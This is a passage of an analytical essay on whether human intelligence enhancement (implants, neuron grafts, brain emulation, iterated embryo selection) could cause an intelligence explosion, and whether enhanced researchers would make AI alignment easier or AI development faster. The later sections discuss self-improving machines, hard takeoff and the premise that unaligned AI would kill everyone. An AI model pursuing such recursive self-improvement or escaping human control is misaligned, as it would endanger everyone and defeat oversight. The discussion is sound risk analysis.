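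Speech implants give some support to the first half of this argument, because their software learns to decode what a brain is representing. The second half doesn't follow, because a skill depends on the strengths of an enormous number of synapses, and stimulating neurons does not set those strengths directly. Software that translated perfectly could put a machine's answer into someone's mind, but the machine would still have done the reasoning.

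*Be the AGI you want to see in the world*, a proposal whose authors call it highly speculative, suggests a way to avoid having to write the program. Engineers would connect electrodes in the brain to an artificial network and train the network to predict the brain's activity and write activity back. The network might work as extra cortex. But a network trained this way learns to do what the brain would have done anyway, so any gain would have to come from the network's size or speed.

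### Linking two brains and adding neurons

Surgeons could also run the wires between two people's brains. Benson-Tilsen thinks this might need some 10,000 connections, about a hundredth as many as wiring one brain to itself, which would make it feasible much sooner. The pair could share things that are hard to put into words, with less delay than in speech. It is unclear, even to Benson-Tilsen, whether they would solve problems that two people talking could not. By comparison, the two halves of one brain share 20,000 times as many fibres and have developed together.

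The partner could instead be a mass of neurons kept alive outside the body. No skull would limit its size, but it would still have to communicate through the same scarce electrodes. It would also have to do something useful, and biologists are a long way from growing tissue that thinks. In the DishBrain experiment, neurons in a dish got better at a simple version of the video game Pong.

Transplantation puts the new neurons inside the head, where they can form natural synapses. Benson-Tilsen suggests transplanting more than 100 million. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so 100 million would add only 0.6 per cent, and a large gain would presumably require many more neurons or a very good choice of where to put them. In 2022 Revah and colleagues showed that clumps of human neurons transplanted into young rats could connect with the rats' own neurons. This would be harder in an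 adult human brain, which is larger and less adaptable, and a badly connected graft might cause seizures. Extra neurons also wouldn't help much if the main limit on thought is long-distance wiring.

Biologists could also combine transplants with gene editing. They would edit the neurons in a dish and discard those in which the edit failed, which avoids having to get editing tools into billions of cells in a living brain. But the patient's original neurons would stay unedited, so the effect would depend on how much of the thinking the new ones took over.

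### What a brain emulation needs

A brain emulation would copy a whole brain rather than add to one. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation, which reproduces the processes that cause a brain's outputs, from simulation, which produces the same outputs by any means that works. A language model trained on a dead man's diary, for example, might write convincingly in his style. But if someone asked it about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the man would either remember the holiday or say that it didn't.

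To make a brain emulation, technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices or swell it with a gel, and photograph it at a resolution of about 15 millionths of a millimetre. Software would then trace every neuron and synapse. This process destroys the brain and produces a wiring diagram, or connectome. Researchers would also need a model of how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs and changes with experience, and a computer large enough to run the whole system.

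The next table shows how far this had got in late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, for about ten worms | Reproduce basic movements |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Predict activity in the circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, partly checked | Cover parts of the cortex |
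| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 104 neurons fully checked | Full neuron count, with estimated wiring |

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm's nervous system for nearly forty years, but the diagram alone has not been enough to produce a faithful emulation of the worm. The most advanced attempt, BAAIWorm, wriggles convincingly but can't learn and does not represent any particular worm, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo whose author made its rough estimates with the help of an AI model.

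The human row is also easy to misread, because the simulation it describes contains nobody's memories. Lu and colleagues ran a model with 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They had no synapse-level map of a human brain, so they estimated the connections from medical scans in which each point is three millimetres across. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled a volunteer's brain scans. The simulation does show that computers can now handle this many simplified neurons.

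Scanning a whole brain is difficult because of the scale of the work. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that having people correct the software's tracing errors would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. For the human sample, correction took over 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. AI is rapidly taking over this work. If AI did all the correction, the memo estimates, a human scan would take a year with 16,000 microscopes, whose parts would cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

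The cost of modelling the neurons is harder to estimate because nobody knows how much detail is enough. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but much less about how synapses change over hours and days. They can't watch these changes throughout a brain because imaging all its synapses destroys it. Most current models therefore keep the strengths of the synapses fixed. The memo's author expects such an emulation to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but form no new memories, which would make it useless as a researcher. Slight errors in the rules for synapses could also alter the emulated person's emotions and motives.

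Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording a living brain before scanning it, but nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once in any animal, and mouse brain tissue scatters too much light to allow it. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend using worms, fish and flies to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, then applying the rules to larger brains. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". The memo's author expects AI to match people well before that, and thinks that even with superintelligent help a human emulation would take about another year, because tissue takes time to process and someone has to test the method on mice.

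### What changes once a mind is software

An emulation could run faster than the original brain. The memo's calculation assumes that the computer updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and that all the chips must finish each step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step can last 20 microseconds. The arithmetic takes about 11 of those, which leaves about 9 for communication between chips. At ten times human speed, each step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone. More chips would help up to a point, but at a hundred times human speed, sending a single message across the network would take the whole step. Early emulations would therefore think a few times faster than people, unless someone found a much simpler model that worked as well.

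Emulations would also be expensive. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $40,000 an hour. That may be too few chips, because the memo also estimates that the synapses would fill 3 to 5 petabytes of memory. At 80 gigabytes per chip, storing them would take at least 37,500 chips unless someone compresses the data. Newer chips hold more than three times as much, so an emulation should need fewer of them.

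The ability to copy emulations matters more than their speed. Training an experienced scientist takes decades, but once one has been emulated, running a second copy requires only more hardware. By the memo's figures, 1 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2026 could run twenty emulations.

Copying also lets developers test small changes. They could alter one copy, give it and an unaltered copy the same problems, then keep the change if it helped and delete it if it did not, which no surgeon can do with a patient. Because no skull would limit growth, developers could also add neurons, as *Biological superintelligence* suggests. But developers could emulate a brain without knowing which changes would improve it. They would have to find out by trial and error, with a person as the test subject, and some effects might take months of that person's experience to appear.

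### Whether an emulation is an enhanced human

A faithful emulation would have a person's memories and character, and would presumably insist that it was that person, but it would have no body. At normal speed it would be only as intelligent as the person was, so it would not be an enhanced human until someone sped it up or altered it. Each alteration may leave less of the original person, which would weaken the case for calling the emulation human. If an artificial network gradually took over a living brain's work instead, there would be no obvious point at which the human stopped and the machine began.

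Whether enhanced humans could cause a hard takeoff, meaning one that lasts months at most, depends heavily on whether an emulation counts as an enhanced human. Every other known method of enhancing people includes a step that biology makes slow, such as a childhood, or recovery from surgery followed by months of learning to use new connections. Without emulation, a hard takeoff by the direct route therefore looks very unlikely. An emulation avoids those slow steps. If it counts as an enhanced human, anyone who rules out a hard takeoff through enhanced humans has to show that software minds could not improve each other quickly. If it counts as a machine, the same events belong to the indirect route, in which people build something that takes off.

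Brain emulation would be just as dangerous under another name. Benson-Tilsen, one of the strongest supporters of human amplification, is sceptical of emulation partly because it is difficult but mainly because it is dangerous. According to the memo, emulation probably won't matter much in practice, because ordinary AI will probably arrive first and do the same work for far less money. Emulation could matter more if governments stopped AI development for decades but let work on emulation continue.

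## How fast enhanced people could produce still smarter people

The direct route to an intelligence explosion is a loop in which researchers find a way to make people more intelligent, some of those people become researchers, and they find a better way. How fast the loop runs depends on how long each cycle takes and how much it improves the research.

### A simple model

Let research effectiveness mean how quickly the people working on enhancement can solve a problem of a given difficulty. IQ would not work as the measure, because it gives only a person's rank. If each cycle multiplies research effectiveness by 1 + *g* and takes time *T*, then:

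doubling time = *T* × ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

If each cycle raises effectiveness by 50 per cent (*g* = 0.5), effectiveness doubles every 1.71 cycles. Doubling takes about 43 years if a cycle lasts 25 years, roughly a human generation, and about five months if a cycle lasts three months.

Short cycles can make up for tiny gains per cycle. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares an investment that multiplies the stake by 100 in a year with one that multiplies it by 1.001 in an hour. Reinvesting in the second every hour for a year would multiply the stake by about 6,300.

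The gain may also change from one cycle to the next. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent increase in intelligence that leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Those gains never add up to more than about 21 per cent. If the first gain were 50 per cent and each later gain were half the one before, effectiveness would level off at about 2.4 times its starting value. If the gain held at 50 per cent, effectiveness would rise 58-fold in ten cycles. If the gain doubled each cycle, from 50 per cent to 100, 200 and 400, effectiveness would rise 45-fold in four cycles, though that would take a century at 25 years a cycle.

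Yudkowsky calls this process cognitive reinvestment, meaning the use of intelligence to get more intelligence, and compares it to a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the enhancement loop, *k* would be the size of each improvement relative to the one before, so Chalmers's shrinking series has a *k* of one half. Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. If *k* is well below 1, the process dies out, and attempts at genetic engineering or cloning Einstein turn out not to be worthwhile. If *k* is about 1, growth is steady, like that of the world economy. If *k* is far above 1 and the cycles are short, there is an explosion.

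The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows why a rapid intelligence explosion would need short cycles of enhancement. Each fission in the reactor caused an average of 1.0006 more (*k* = 1.0006), and output doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that come out late. With the same *k* and no need for the late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Human enhancement would be slow for a similar reason if each cycle had to wait for children to grow up.

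### What a childhood does to the feedback

Yudkowsky had worked out much of this in a late 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He claimed that a machine able to rewrite its own mind should either stall or improve very fast, because a slow, steady rise would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

The mathematics behind the claim is simple. When a process feeds on its own output *y*, its speed depends on how far it has already got:

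d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*)

If *f* rises steeply enough, for example as *y*², the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. No real process reaches infinity, but one that followed this equation would accelerate until it hit some physical limit.

A childhood changes the equation. The adults doing research today owe their abilities to methods that existed *T* years ago, so the speed depends on the level at that time:

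d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*(*t* − *T*))

However steeply *f* rises, *y* now stays finite at every date, because today's discoveries cannot improve the researchers of the next *T* years. Enhanced people could therefore have very strong feedback and still progress slowly. Yudkowsky's argument about machines does not cover this combination.

Yudkowsky seems to agree about people. When a reader asked in 2008 whether someone who modified the genes that build brains would be doing the same thing with a longer cycle, he replied that the returns would be slow even before counting the eighteen years it takes a child to grow up. He thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 would change society almost beyond imagining, but would not amount to an intelligence explosion.

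### Chalmers's condition

For the gains to continue, smarter people must be better at making smarter people. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, which says that any rise in intelligence brings a matching rise in the ability to create intelligent minds. In his formal version, *G* measures some ability of a mind, and *G*′ is the highest *G* that this mind could give to something it creates. An intelligence explosion follows if two conditions hold. First, our *G*′ is higher than our *G*, so we can create something more able than ourselves. Second, a mind with δ times the *G* of another has at least δ times the other's *G*′.

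It follows that if our first successors are δ times as able as us, their own successors can be at least δ² times as able as us, and so on. A hundredfold rise, which Chalmers suggests as a possible threshold for superintelligence, takes at most ln 100 / ln δ generations. In the simple model above, δ is 1 + *g*.

The condition could hold for emulations but fail for people whose brains have to fit inside a skull. It could also hold for a while and then stop. Chalmers expects brain enhancement that keeps a biological core to be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion", because biological tissue is slow and the brain's structure may limit what it can think.

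To support the thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person would have invented nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. Thorstad also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

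The second objection is especially relevant to people selected for IQ. Raising IQ would increase *g* only to the extent that IQ helps people invent better enhancement methods. That work also requires patience, laboratory skill and good judgement about which problems to work on, and a polygenic score for IQ may capture little of these.

### Evidence on the gain per cycle

Nobody has measured *g*, since no enhanced person has done research yet. Evidence about it comes from evolution, exceptional people and the history of science.

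Yudkowsky relies most on evidence from evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and our ancestors' intelligence rose over several million years without any sign that each step took far longer than the last. For example, evolving from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as evolving to *Homo erectus*. The brain also grew as it became more efficient, even though it now uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra intelligence had become less and less valuable, a more efficient brain should have shrunk to save energy.

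The main objection is that much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was a one-time gain. Once people could talk, and later write, knowledge accumulated across millions of people and thousands of years, and the Moon landing depended on that knowledge. If language accounts for most of the gap, a better brain that already has language might gain far less. Yudkowsky replies that we may have only just crossed this threshold, since people still cannot copy a skill directly from one head to another, and that other thresholds probably lie ahead. That may be true of minds in general, but embryo selection only recombines genetic variants that people already carry, whereas the change from ape to human involved new variants and millions of years of evolution. The comparison with chimpanzees is therefore weak evidence about *g* for enhanced people.

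Differences among living people are more relevant. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who awed his colleagues. His brain was less than twice the average size, but he achieved far more than twice as much as an average scientist. Brain size and IQ correlate at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or illness may explain part of that. This suggests that ability could increase greatly without a larger skull.

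One man is a poor sample, especially one chosen for his achievements. Better evidence comes from long-running American research on children who scored in the top 1 per cent on mathematics tests. Those near the top of this group later produced more patents and scientific publications than those near the bottom, so extra ability still seems to help at that level. But the research cannot show what happens at 5 or 7 SD, where there are almost no people to study.

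If a few exceptional people make most of the important discoveries, *g* could be much larger than one would expect from the change in the average, because raising the average makes such people far more common. For example, a field that had one person 5 SD above the original average might then have a hundred.

A hundred geniuses would probably not achieve a hundred times as much as one. Yudkowsky observes that science changed the world no faster between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though there were far more scientists. He also describes a 1999 chess match in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, took four months to beat more than fifty thousand people who voted on their moves over the internet. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that Kasparov could read the other side's discussions, which weakens the example. Still, people can't combine their brains into one, so a hundred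 geniuses would have to explain their ideas to each other in words.

Faster thinking would also help mathematicians, who are limited mainly by how fast they think, more than astronomers, who are limited by their instruments. Yudkowsky remarks that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. He adds that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that the scientists rather than the equipment are usually the limit. In enhancement research, faster thinking would help people design better polygenic scores but would do little to shorten the wait to see how a child turns out.

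A 2013 post on Econlib, an economics website, gives a blunter reason for doubt. High-IQ adults do not become more intelligent over time, and neither do people who spend their careers studying intelligence. This is true, but those researchers had no tool for changing an adult's intelligence, so they could not use their discoveries to make themselves smarter. Their failure shows that understanding intelligence is not enough to raise it, but leaves open what would happen if the tools existed.

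### Falling returns to research

Even if smarter people are much better researchers, research problems may get harder faster than people get smarter. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at their usual rate rose eighteenfold.

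If enhancement became harder as quickly as chip-making did, the field would need about 5.4 times as much effective research after 25 years to keep progressing at the same rate. A gain of 50 per cent per generation would fall far short of that, unless the number of researchers also grew.

The same figures look more encouraging when measured against progress instead of time. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times in this period, and each doubling made the next only about 14 per cent harder. If each cycle of enhancement doubled researchers' effectiveness and made the next problem 14 per cent harder, the cycles would speed up. Whether this would happen depends on how much harder enhancement gets with each gain in intelligence, and there is no data on that.

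Enhancement is a young field, which makes high returns more likely at first. Thorstad accepts that early research often has constant or even increasing returns, and that falling returns may not matter much for a project that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. Falling returns matter more for a project that has to multiply its results many times over.

### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

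Hanson doubted that any small group could pull far ahead by improving its own abilities. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan to use computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team understood where computing was going years before almost anyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

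In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson concluded that a few brilliant insights are not enough and that most tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community". A group that kept its discoveries to itself would lose access to most of this progress. Hanson has since made the same point about AI. The LessWrong post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him as doubting that there is a "lumpy conceptual essence" to being better, meaning a single key improvement from which the others follow.

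Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not affect the part of the mind that does the hard work. A word processor helps people rearrange sentences, but not think of good ones. A tool expected to make people 20 per cent better at intellectual work might make them only 2 per cent better. The tool-builders would then be hardly any better at building the next tool, and *k* would be far below 1. Yudkowsky expected a very different result from a mind that could change its own basic workings.

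This reply is stronger for enhanced people than for people with better software, because a genetic change that raises intelligence affects the thinking itself. But Yudkowsky gave a second reason for Engelbart's failure, which applies to enhanced people too. If a group produces only 1 per cent of the progress it depends on, making the group 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5 per cent. An enhancement laboratory depends on other people for its sequencing machines, chemicals, microscopes and computers, and for most of the biological knowledge it uses.

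Hanson therefore seems right about the first enhanced people, who would be too few to speed up a large field much unless they solved a problem that everyone else was stuck on. His objection would weaken as their numbers grew, since they could eventually become the large community he thought progress requires, though that would take at least a generation.

### Why the cycles are long

The cycle time has three main parts: developing a better method, testing it, and waiting for the people it produces to grow up. Smarter researchers can greatly shorten the first part but can do much less to shorten the other two.

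Thorstad points out that if the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time become arbitrarily fast, but a bottleneck keeps the rest from changing, the whole process can become only ten times as fast. Suppose each cycle consists of five years of research and twenty years for the children to grow up. Even if researchers could solve every problem instantly, the cycle would still take twenty years, which is only 1.25 times as fast.

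Chalmers describes a computer-based mind that takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The successor makes the same improvement in one year, the next in six months, and so on. If nothing got in the way, the whole infinite series would take four years. This works because everything in the cycle speeds up together, whereas children with faster minds would not reach adulthood in half the time.

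Enhanced people might start contributing to research earlier, though. Some very gifted people do original mathematics in their teens, and people with IQs of 175 might commonly do so. If each cycle took fifteen years and raised research effectiveness by 50 per cent, effectiveness would double every 26 years instead of every 43, which is still far from a hard takeoff.

The philosopher David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, is enthusiastic about enhancement but agrees that changing embryos is slow. He expects the gains to build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years and says this would not amount to a "Biosingularity". He puts his hopes in adults who edit their own genes, use the added intelligence to design better edits, and test combinations on computers before trying them. Each round of improvement would then not have to wait for a child to grow up.

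Genetic changes would still need testing. In Pearce's example, scientists gave mice extra copies of a gene involved in learning. The mice learned better but also seemed more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who copies the change and then adds a second one to reduce the pain. Each correction can have its own side effects, and some might take years to appear.

Pearce acknowledges that proper trials would take decades, and he doubts that most proposals would get past ethics committees. He expects "biohackers" to go ahead without permission. Some might, but they would still have to wait to find out whether the treatment worked. If the benefit is better research, it could take months or years to distinguish a real improvement from enthusiasm or luck. A few people experimenting on themselves also couldn't easily tell which of several changes had helped. Editing adults' genes might therefore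 shorten the cycle from decades to a few years, if someone first finds a way to get the edits into enough brain cells.

### Why laboratory generations do not solve the problem

Iterated embryo selection might fit a dozen generations into a year, but it speeds up only the selection. In every round, technicians choose embryos with the same polygenic score, which geneticists built by studying people who had already grown up. Geneticists can't tell from an embryo in a dish whether the score was right, so they would still have to wait for the resulting children to grow up to find out.

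A programme that ran twelve rounds in a year would therefore complete one cycle of the loop, with a large *g*, instead of twelve cycles with a short *T*. The researchers would have used up twelve rounds' worth of genetic variation without learning anything new about intelligence. If the score mistakenly favoured some variants, such as one that improves test results but harms judgement, each round would make those variants more common.

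Researchers could start learning how well the method worked before the children became scientists. Psychologists can give useful intelligence tests to ten-year-olds, and doctors would notice many developmental problems earlier. Geneticists could use those results to improve the score, so feedback about the method might take ten years, while feedback through smarter researchers would take twenty or more. Clinics could also start a new group of children every year with the latest methods. After the first group grew up, an improved group would reach adulthood each year, but the knowledge used to produce it would be about twenty years old.

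### Millidge's timetable

Millidge expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years to reach wide use, and the first children to need at least another 20 before they contribute much to science. The essay's total, which includes some further time for the new scientists to solve particular problems, is at least 40 to 50 years.

The first estimate depends on technology that does not exist yet. Millidge's plan relies on human eggs and sperm made in the laboratory, artificial wombs, much better genetic studies and reliable editing at many places in the genome. As far as Millidge knew, no one had grown any animal embryo from fertilisation to birth in an artificial womb. But women could carry a first group of a few thousand children, so the loop could begin on a small scale before artificial wombs were ready.

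Millidge also calculates that $1 trillion, roughly the scale of investment in AI data centres, would pay for 10 million births a year at $100,000 per child, about the price of IVF and a surrogate mother today. The price is doubtful. No one could hire 10 million surrogates a year at today's rates, so the figure depends on artificial wombs costing no more than surrogates do now. It also assumes that selection and editing add little to the cost.

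The larger omission is the cost of raising the children. After twenty years, such a programme would have produced 200 million people, and the oldest would just be starting work. If food, housing and schooling cost $15,000 a year for each child, the annual bill would be $3 trillion. The sponsors would have spent about $50 trillion before the programme produced its first scientist. Millidge expects enhanced people to reinvest their earnings in producing more people like themselves, in an exponential loop, but each generation would take about twenty years to start earning, while a data centre can do so within months of opening.

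Parents might pay much of this if they had these children in place of ones they would have had anyway. The programme could then grow only as fast as parents chose to use it. Benson-Tilsen expects parents to adopt it slowly and unevenly, with some selecting only against disease and others wanting as much intelligence as they could get.

Going that fast would also mean conceiving all 200 million people before anyone had seen how the first of them turned out as adults. A more cautious programme would start with a small group and wait for them to grow up, which would add as much as twenty years to Millidge's total. His estimate is therefore reasonable for the first enhanced scientists but optimistic for large numbers of them, unless AI greatly speeds up the biology.

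### Ceilings

The gains from each cycle might also run out. kh thinks the existing human gene pool contains a limited number of "genetic ideas" for raising intelligence, which would cap how far biology could go at first. To go further, someone would have to invent better ways for a brain to learn and then write them into the genome. kh expects this to be very hard, since genes affect thought only through the long, indirect process of building a brain. kh also says that brain volume is hard to increase much, and that experiments on people would be expensive and might be immoral or illegal.

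Benson-Tilsen, despite wanting strong amplification, also expects people to reach a ceiling fairly quickly and to need at least some decades to get past it. The reason is similar. Selecting and editing existing variants draws on ways of building capable brains that evolution has already produced. Once people have used those up, they will have to discover new ones.

The variants' effects may also stop being additive before people have used them all. Whichever limit comes first, iterated selection would produce most of the available gain in its first one or two cycles. *g* might then be large for the first generation, smaller for the second and close to zero for the third, much like Chalmers's shrinking series.

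The first generation of enhanced people could matter a great deal even without an intelligence explosion. If they made research ten times as effective as it is now and progress then stopped, the world would still have more capable scientists than ever before.

### What a hard takeoff would require

In the table, a hard takeoff means a hundredfold rise in research effectiveness within a year, which is longer than the usual definition allows.

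| Gain per cycle (*g*) | Cycles needed | Longest cycle that fits in a year | Time with 25-year cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 8 days | 1,200 years |
| 0.5 | 11.4 | 32 days | 280 years |
| 1 | 6.6 | 55 days | 170 years |
| 9 | 2 | 6 months | 50 years |

With 25-year cycles, a hard takeoff is impossible whatever the value of *g*, because not even one cycle would finish in time. With a 50 per cent gain, the rise would be too slow even for a soft takeoff. Embryo selection and editing could produce a soft takeoff only if each generation were many times as effective as the last, and the ceilings make that unlikely after the first generation or two.

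Adult gene editing, implants and added brain tissue could have shorter cycles. If surgeons, regulators and patients could somehow complete each cycle in a year, a gain of 100 per cent per cycle would produce a hundredfold rise in under seven years, which would be a soft but fast takeoff. But Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit for adult editing is a gain of 2 or 3 SD, which one or two treatments might reach, and no one has shown that implants or added brain tissue improve reasoning at all.

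Only emulation could plausibly shorten the cycle to weeks. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined emulations running at ten thousand times human speed. In an hour they would do about a year's work and make themselves ten times faster. After a second hour they would reach a million times human speed. The scenario assumes extremely powerful computers built by molecular machines, and Yudkowsky did not expect it to happen. He thought emulations developed on slower computers, running at a hundredth of human speed, would give their owners no special advantage.

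Early emulations would more likely run a few times faster than people. Suppose they ran at five times human speed and needed a year of their own time to design, test and adopt each improvement. Each cycle would then last about 73 days. If each cycle made them 50 per cent more effective, they would become a hundred times as effective in a little over two years, which is a soft takeoff. To get there in one year, they would have to become 2.5 times as effective in every cycle, or run much faster.

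## Enhanced people and the building of machine intelligence

Enhanced people could also cause a hard takeoff indirectly, by building a machine that improves itself. Some people support enhancement mainly because they hope smarter people would make such a machine safe or find a way to stop anyone from building it. Others fear enhancement because they expect it to lead to the machine being built sooner.

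### Enhancing alignment researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve alignment in principle but that nobody alive is close to doing so. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right, much like the many alchemists who believed they were about to make gold. An alchemist who failed could try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a failed attempt at aligning superhuman AI to kill everyone.

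Many AI researchers hope that AI itself will solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They would rather have human researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann, because they assume that modestly enhanced people would keep ordinary human motives. They suggest such people might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Einstein is their model because he arrived at general relativity largely by reasoning from very little evidence.

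Einstein is an awkward model because he took eight years to develop general relativity, published a wrong version in 1913, and spent most of his last thirty years on a unified theory that never worked. Isaac Newton practised alchemy for decades. So even the most intelligent people on record have had the fault that Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement to cure. People beyond that level might not have it, but no such people exist to observe.

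The plan depends on governments first halting frontier AI development for years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement cannot succeed during an AI race, even if medicine developed with AI's help produced people much smarter than Einstein. They consider enhancement the most promising of several approaches that deserve investment, but are very unsure it would work.

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another part of the supplement, also rejects the idea that enhanced people could compete with AI. It compares the attempt to building a part-machine horse with the technology of 1908, the year of Ford's Model T. Someone might eventually make such a horse as fast as a racing car, but not before other people had cars.

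### Why more intelligence might reduce the danger

Benson-Tilsen sets out the arguments on both sides, assuming that enhancement would be open to everyone. *HIA and X-risk part 1* gives the shortest argument in favour, the reversal test, which comes from Bostrom's work on enhancement. Anyone who thinks raising intelligence would be harmful should say whether lowering it would help. If neither change would help, the present level must be the best one, which would be a surprising coincidence. Benson-Tilsen thinks making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and concludes that making them more intelligent probably would.

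But lowering intelligence might well reduce this particular risk. If nobody had an IQ above 130, there might be no advanced AI to worry about, though medicine would suffer. The present level could possibly be the safest. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that societies have adapted their institutions to people as they are now, and that a rapid change could disrupt them.

Another argument is that good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones. Operating on a patient successfully, for example, takes more knowledge than wounding someone with a knife. The difference is greatest when there is only one chance. People trying to build general AI (for Benson-Tilsen, a machine that can reason about unfamiliar problems and improve itself) can fail hundreds of times and learn from each failure, but those trying to make it safe may get only one attempt. They would have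 to succeed by thinking ahead, an ability that enhancement should improve.

This shows that safety needs more ideas, but not that people would have them in time. If a safe machine took a thousand new ideas and an unsafe one a hundred, people who had ideas twice as fast would still reach the unsafe one first.

Smarter AI researchers might also decide to stop building AI. Benson-Tilsen expects very intelligent researchers to see the danger of their own work vividly, just as someone with a good feel for exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of an epidemic while others wait until the hospitals fill up. Researchers who did not see the danger might find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were clearly smarter and better informed.

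Benson-Tilsen also suggests that if millions of gifted scientists were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to take the risk of building AI to find cures. This would probably have only a modest effect, because companies also build AI for profit, and copying a machine costs far less than raising a scientist.

### Why it might increase the danger

In the second essay, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes two kinds of AI research. "Red" research applies more money and computers to proven ideas, while "Blue" research looks for new ones. Enhancement would probably speed up Blue research more, because it is limited by how much hard thinking people can do. Blue research is also difficult to regulate, because someone with a new theory of learning may need only an ordinary computer, whereas inspectors can find a data centre by its power supply.

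Companies that run large data centres would gain by hiring enhanced people. They already attract talented people with money and prestige, despite years of public warnings, and they would make the same offers to enhanced children once they grew up.

Alignment research may also gain less from extra people than AI development does. Engineers can combine a new training method with many existing designs, and a thousand of them can test the combinations at once. In alignment, progress often means finding out why a whole class of solutions cannot work. Benson-Tilsen compares this to P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science, where researchers have shown that entire families of proof strategies must fail. Newcomers who don't learn those results first will probably waste their time. Alignment therefore benefits mostly from a few extraordinary people, whereas AI development also benefits from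 many merely clever ones.

This difference does not clearly favour AI development. If everyone's IQ rose by 7 points, scores above 130 would become about 2.8 times as common, and scores above 175 about ten times as common. But nearly all the additional talent would still be far below 175.

Added intelligence would probably help research more than regulation. Campaigners mostly need time and patience to persuade legislators, and most of the people they must persuade are already adults, whom embryo selection cannot enhance. If research sped up and lawmaking did not, AI developers might eventually get ahead of regulators, much as people who share pirated films have done.

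If alignment research was behind AI development, speeding both up equally would not put it ahead. Suppose that, at today's pace, general AI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, they would take 15 and 30 years. Unsafe AI would still come first, and it would arrive 15 years earlier. But the gap would shrink from 30 years to 15, so a halt to AI development would need to last only half as long. Without a halt, enhanced people could bring disaster sooner, which is a good reason for Yudkowsky and Soares to insist that the halt come first.

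### What depends on expecting AI to kill everyone

Benson-Tilsen assumes that general AI will kill everyone unless someone has solved alignment first, and that alignment is extremely difficult. On these assumptions, every advance in AI's abilities is harmful because it leaves less time to solve alignment.

Several arguments on both sides depend on this premise or something close to it. Smarter researchers would have reason to stop only if their work was that dangerous, and the claim that there is no second attempt holds only if the first failure is fatal. On the other side, the objection that enhanced people would speed up AI research matters only if faster progress is bad. If general AI would probably turn out well, getting it sooner would be good.

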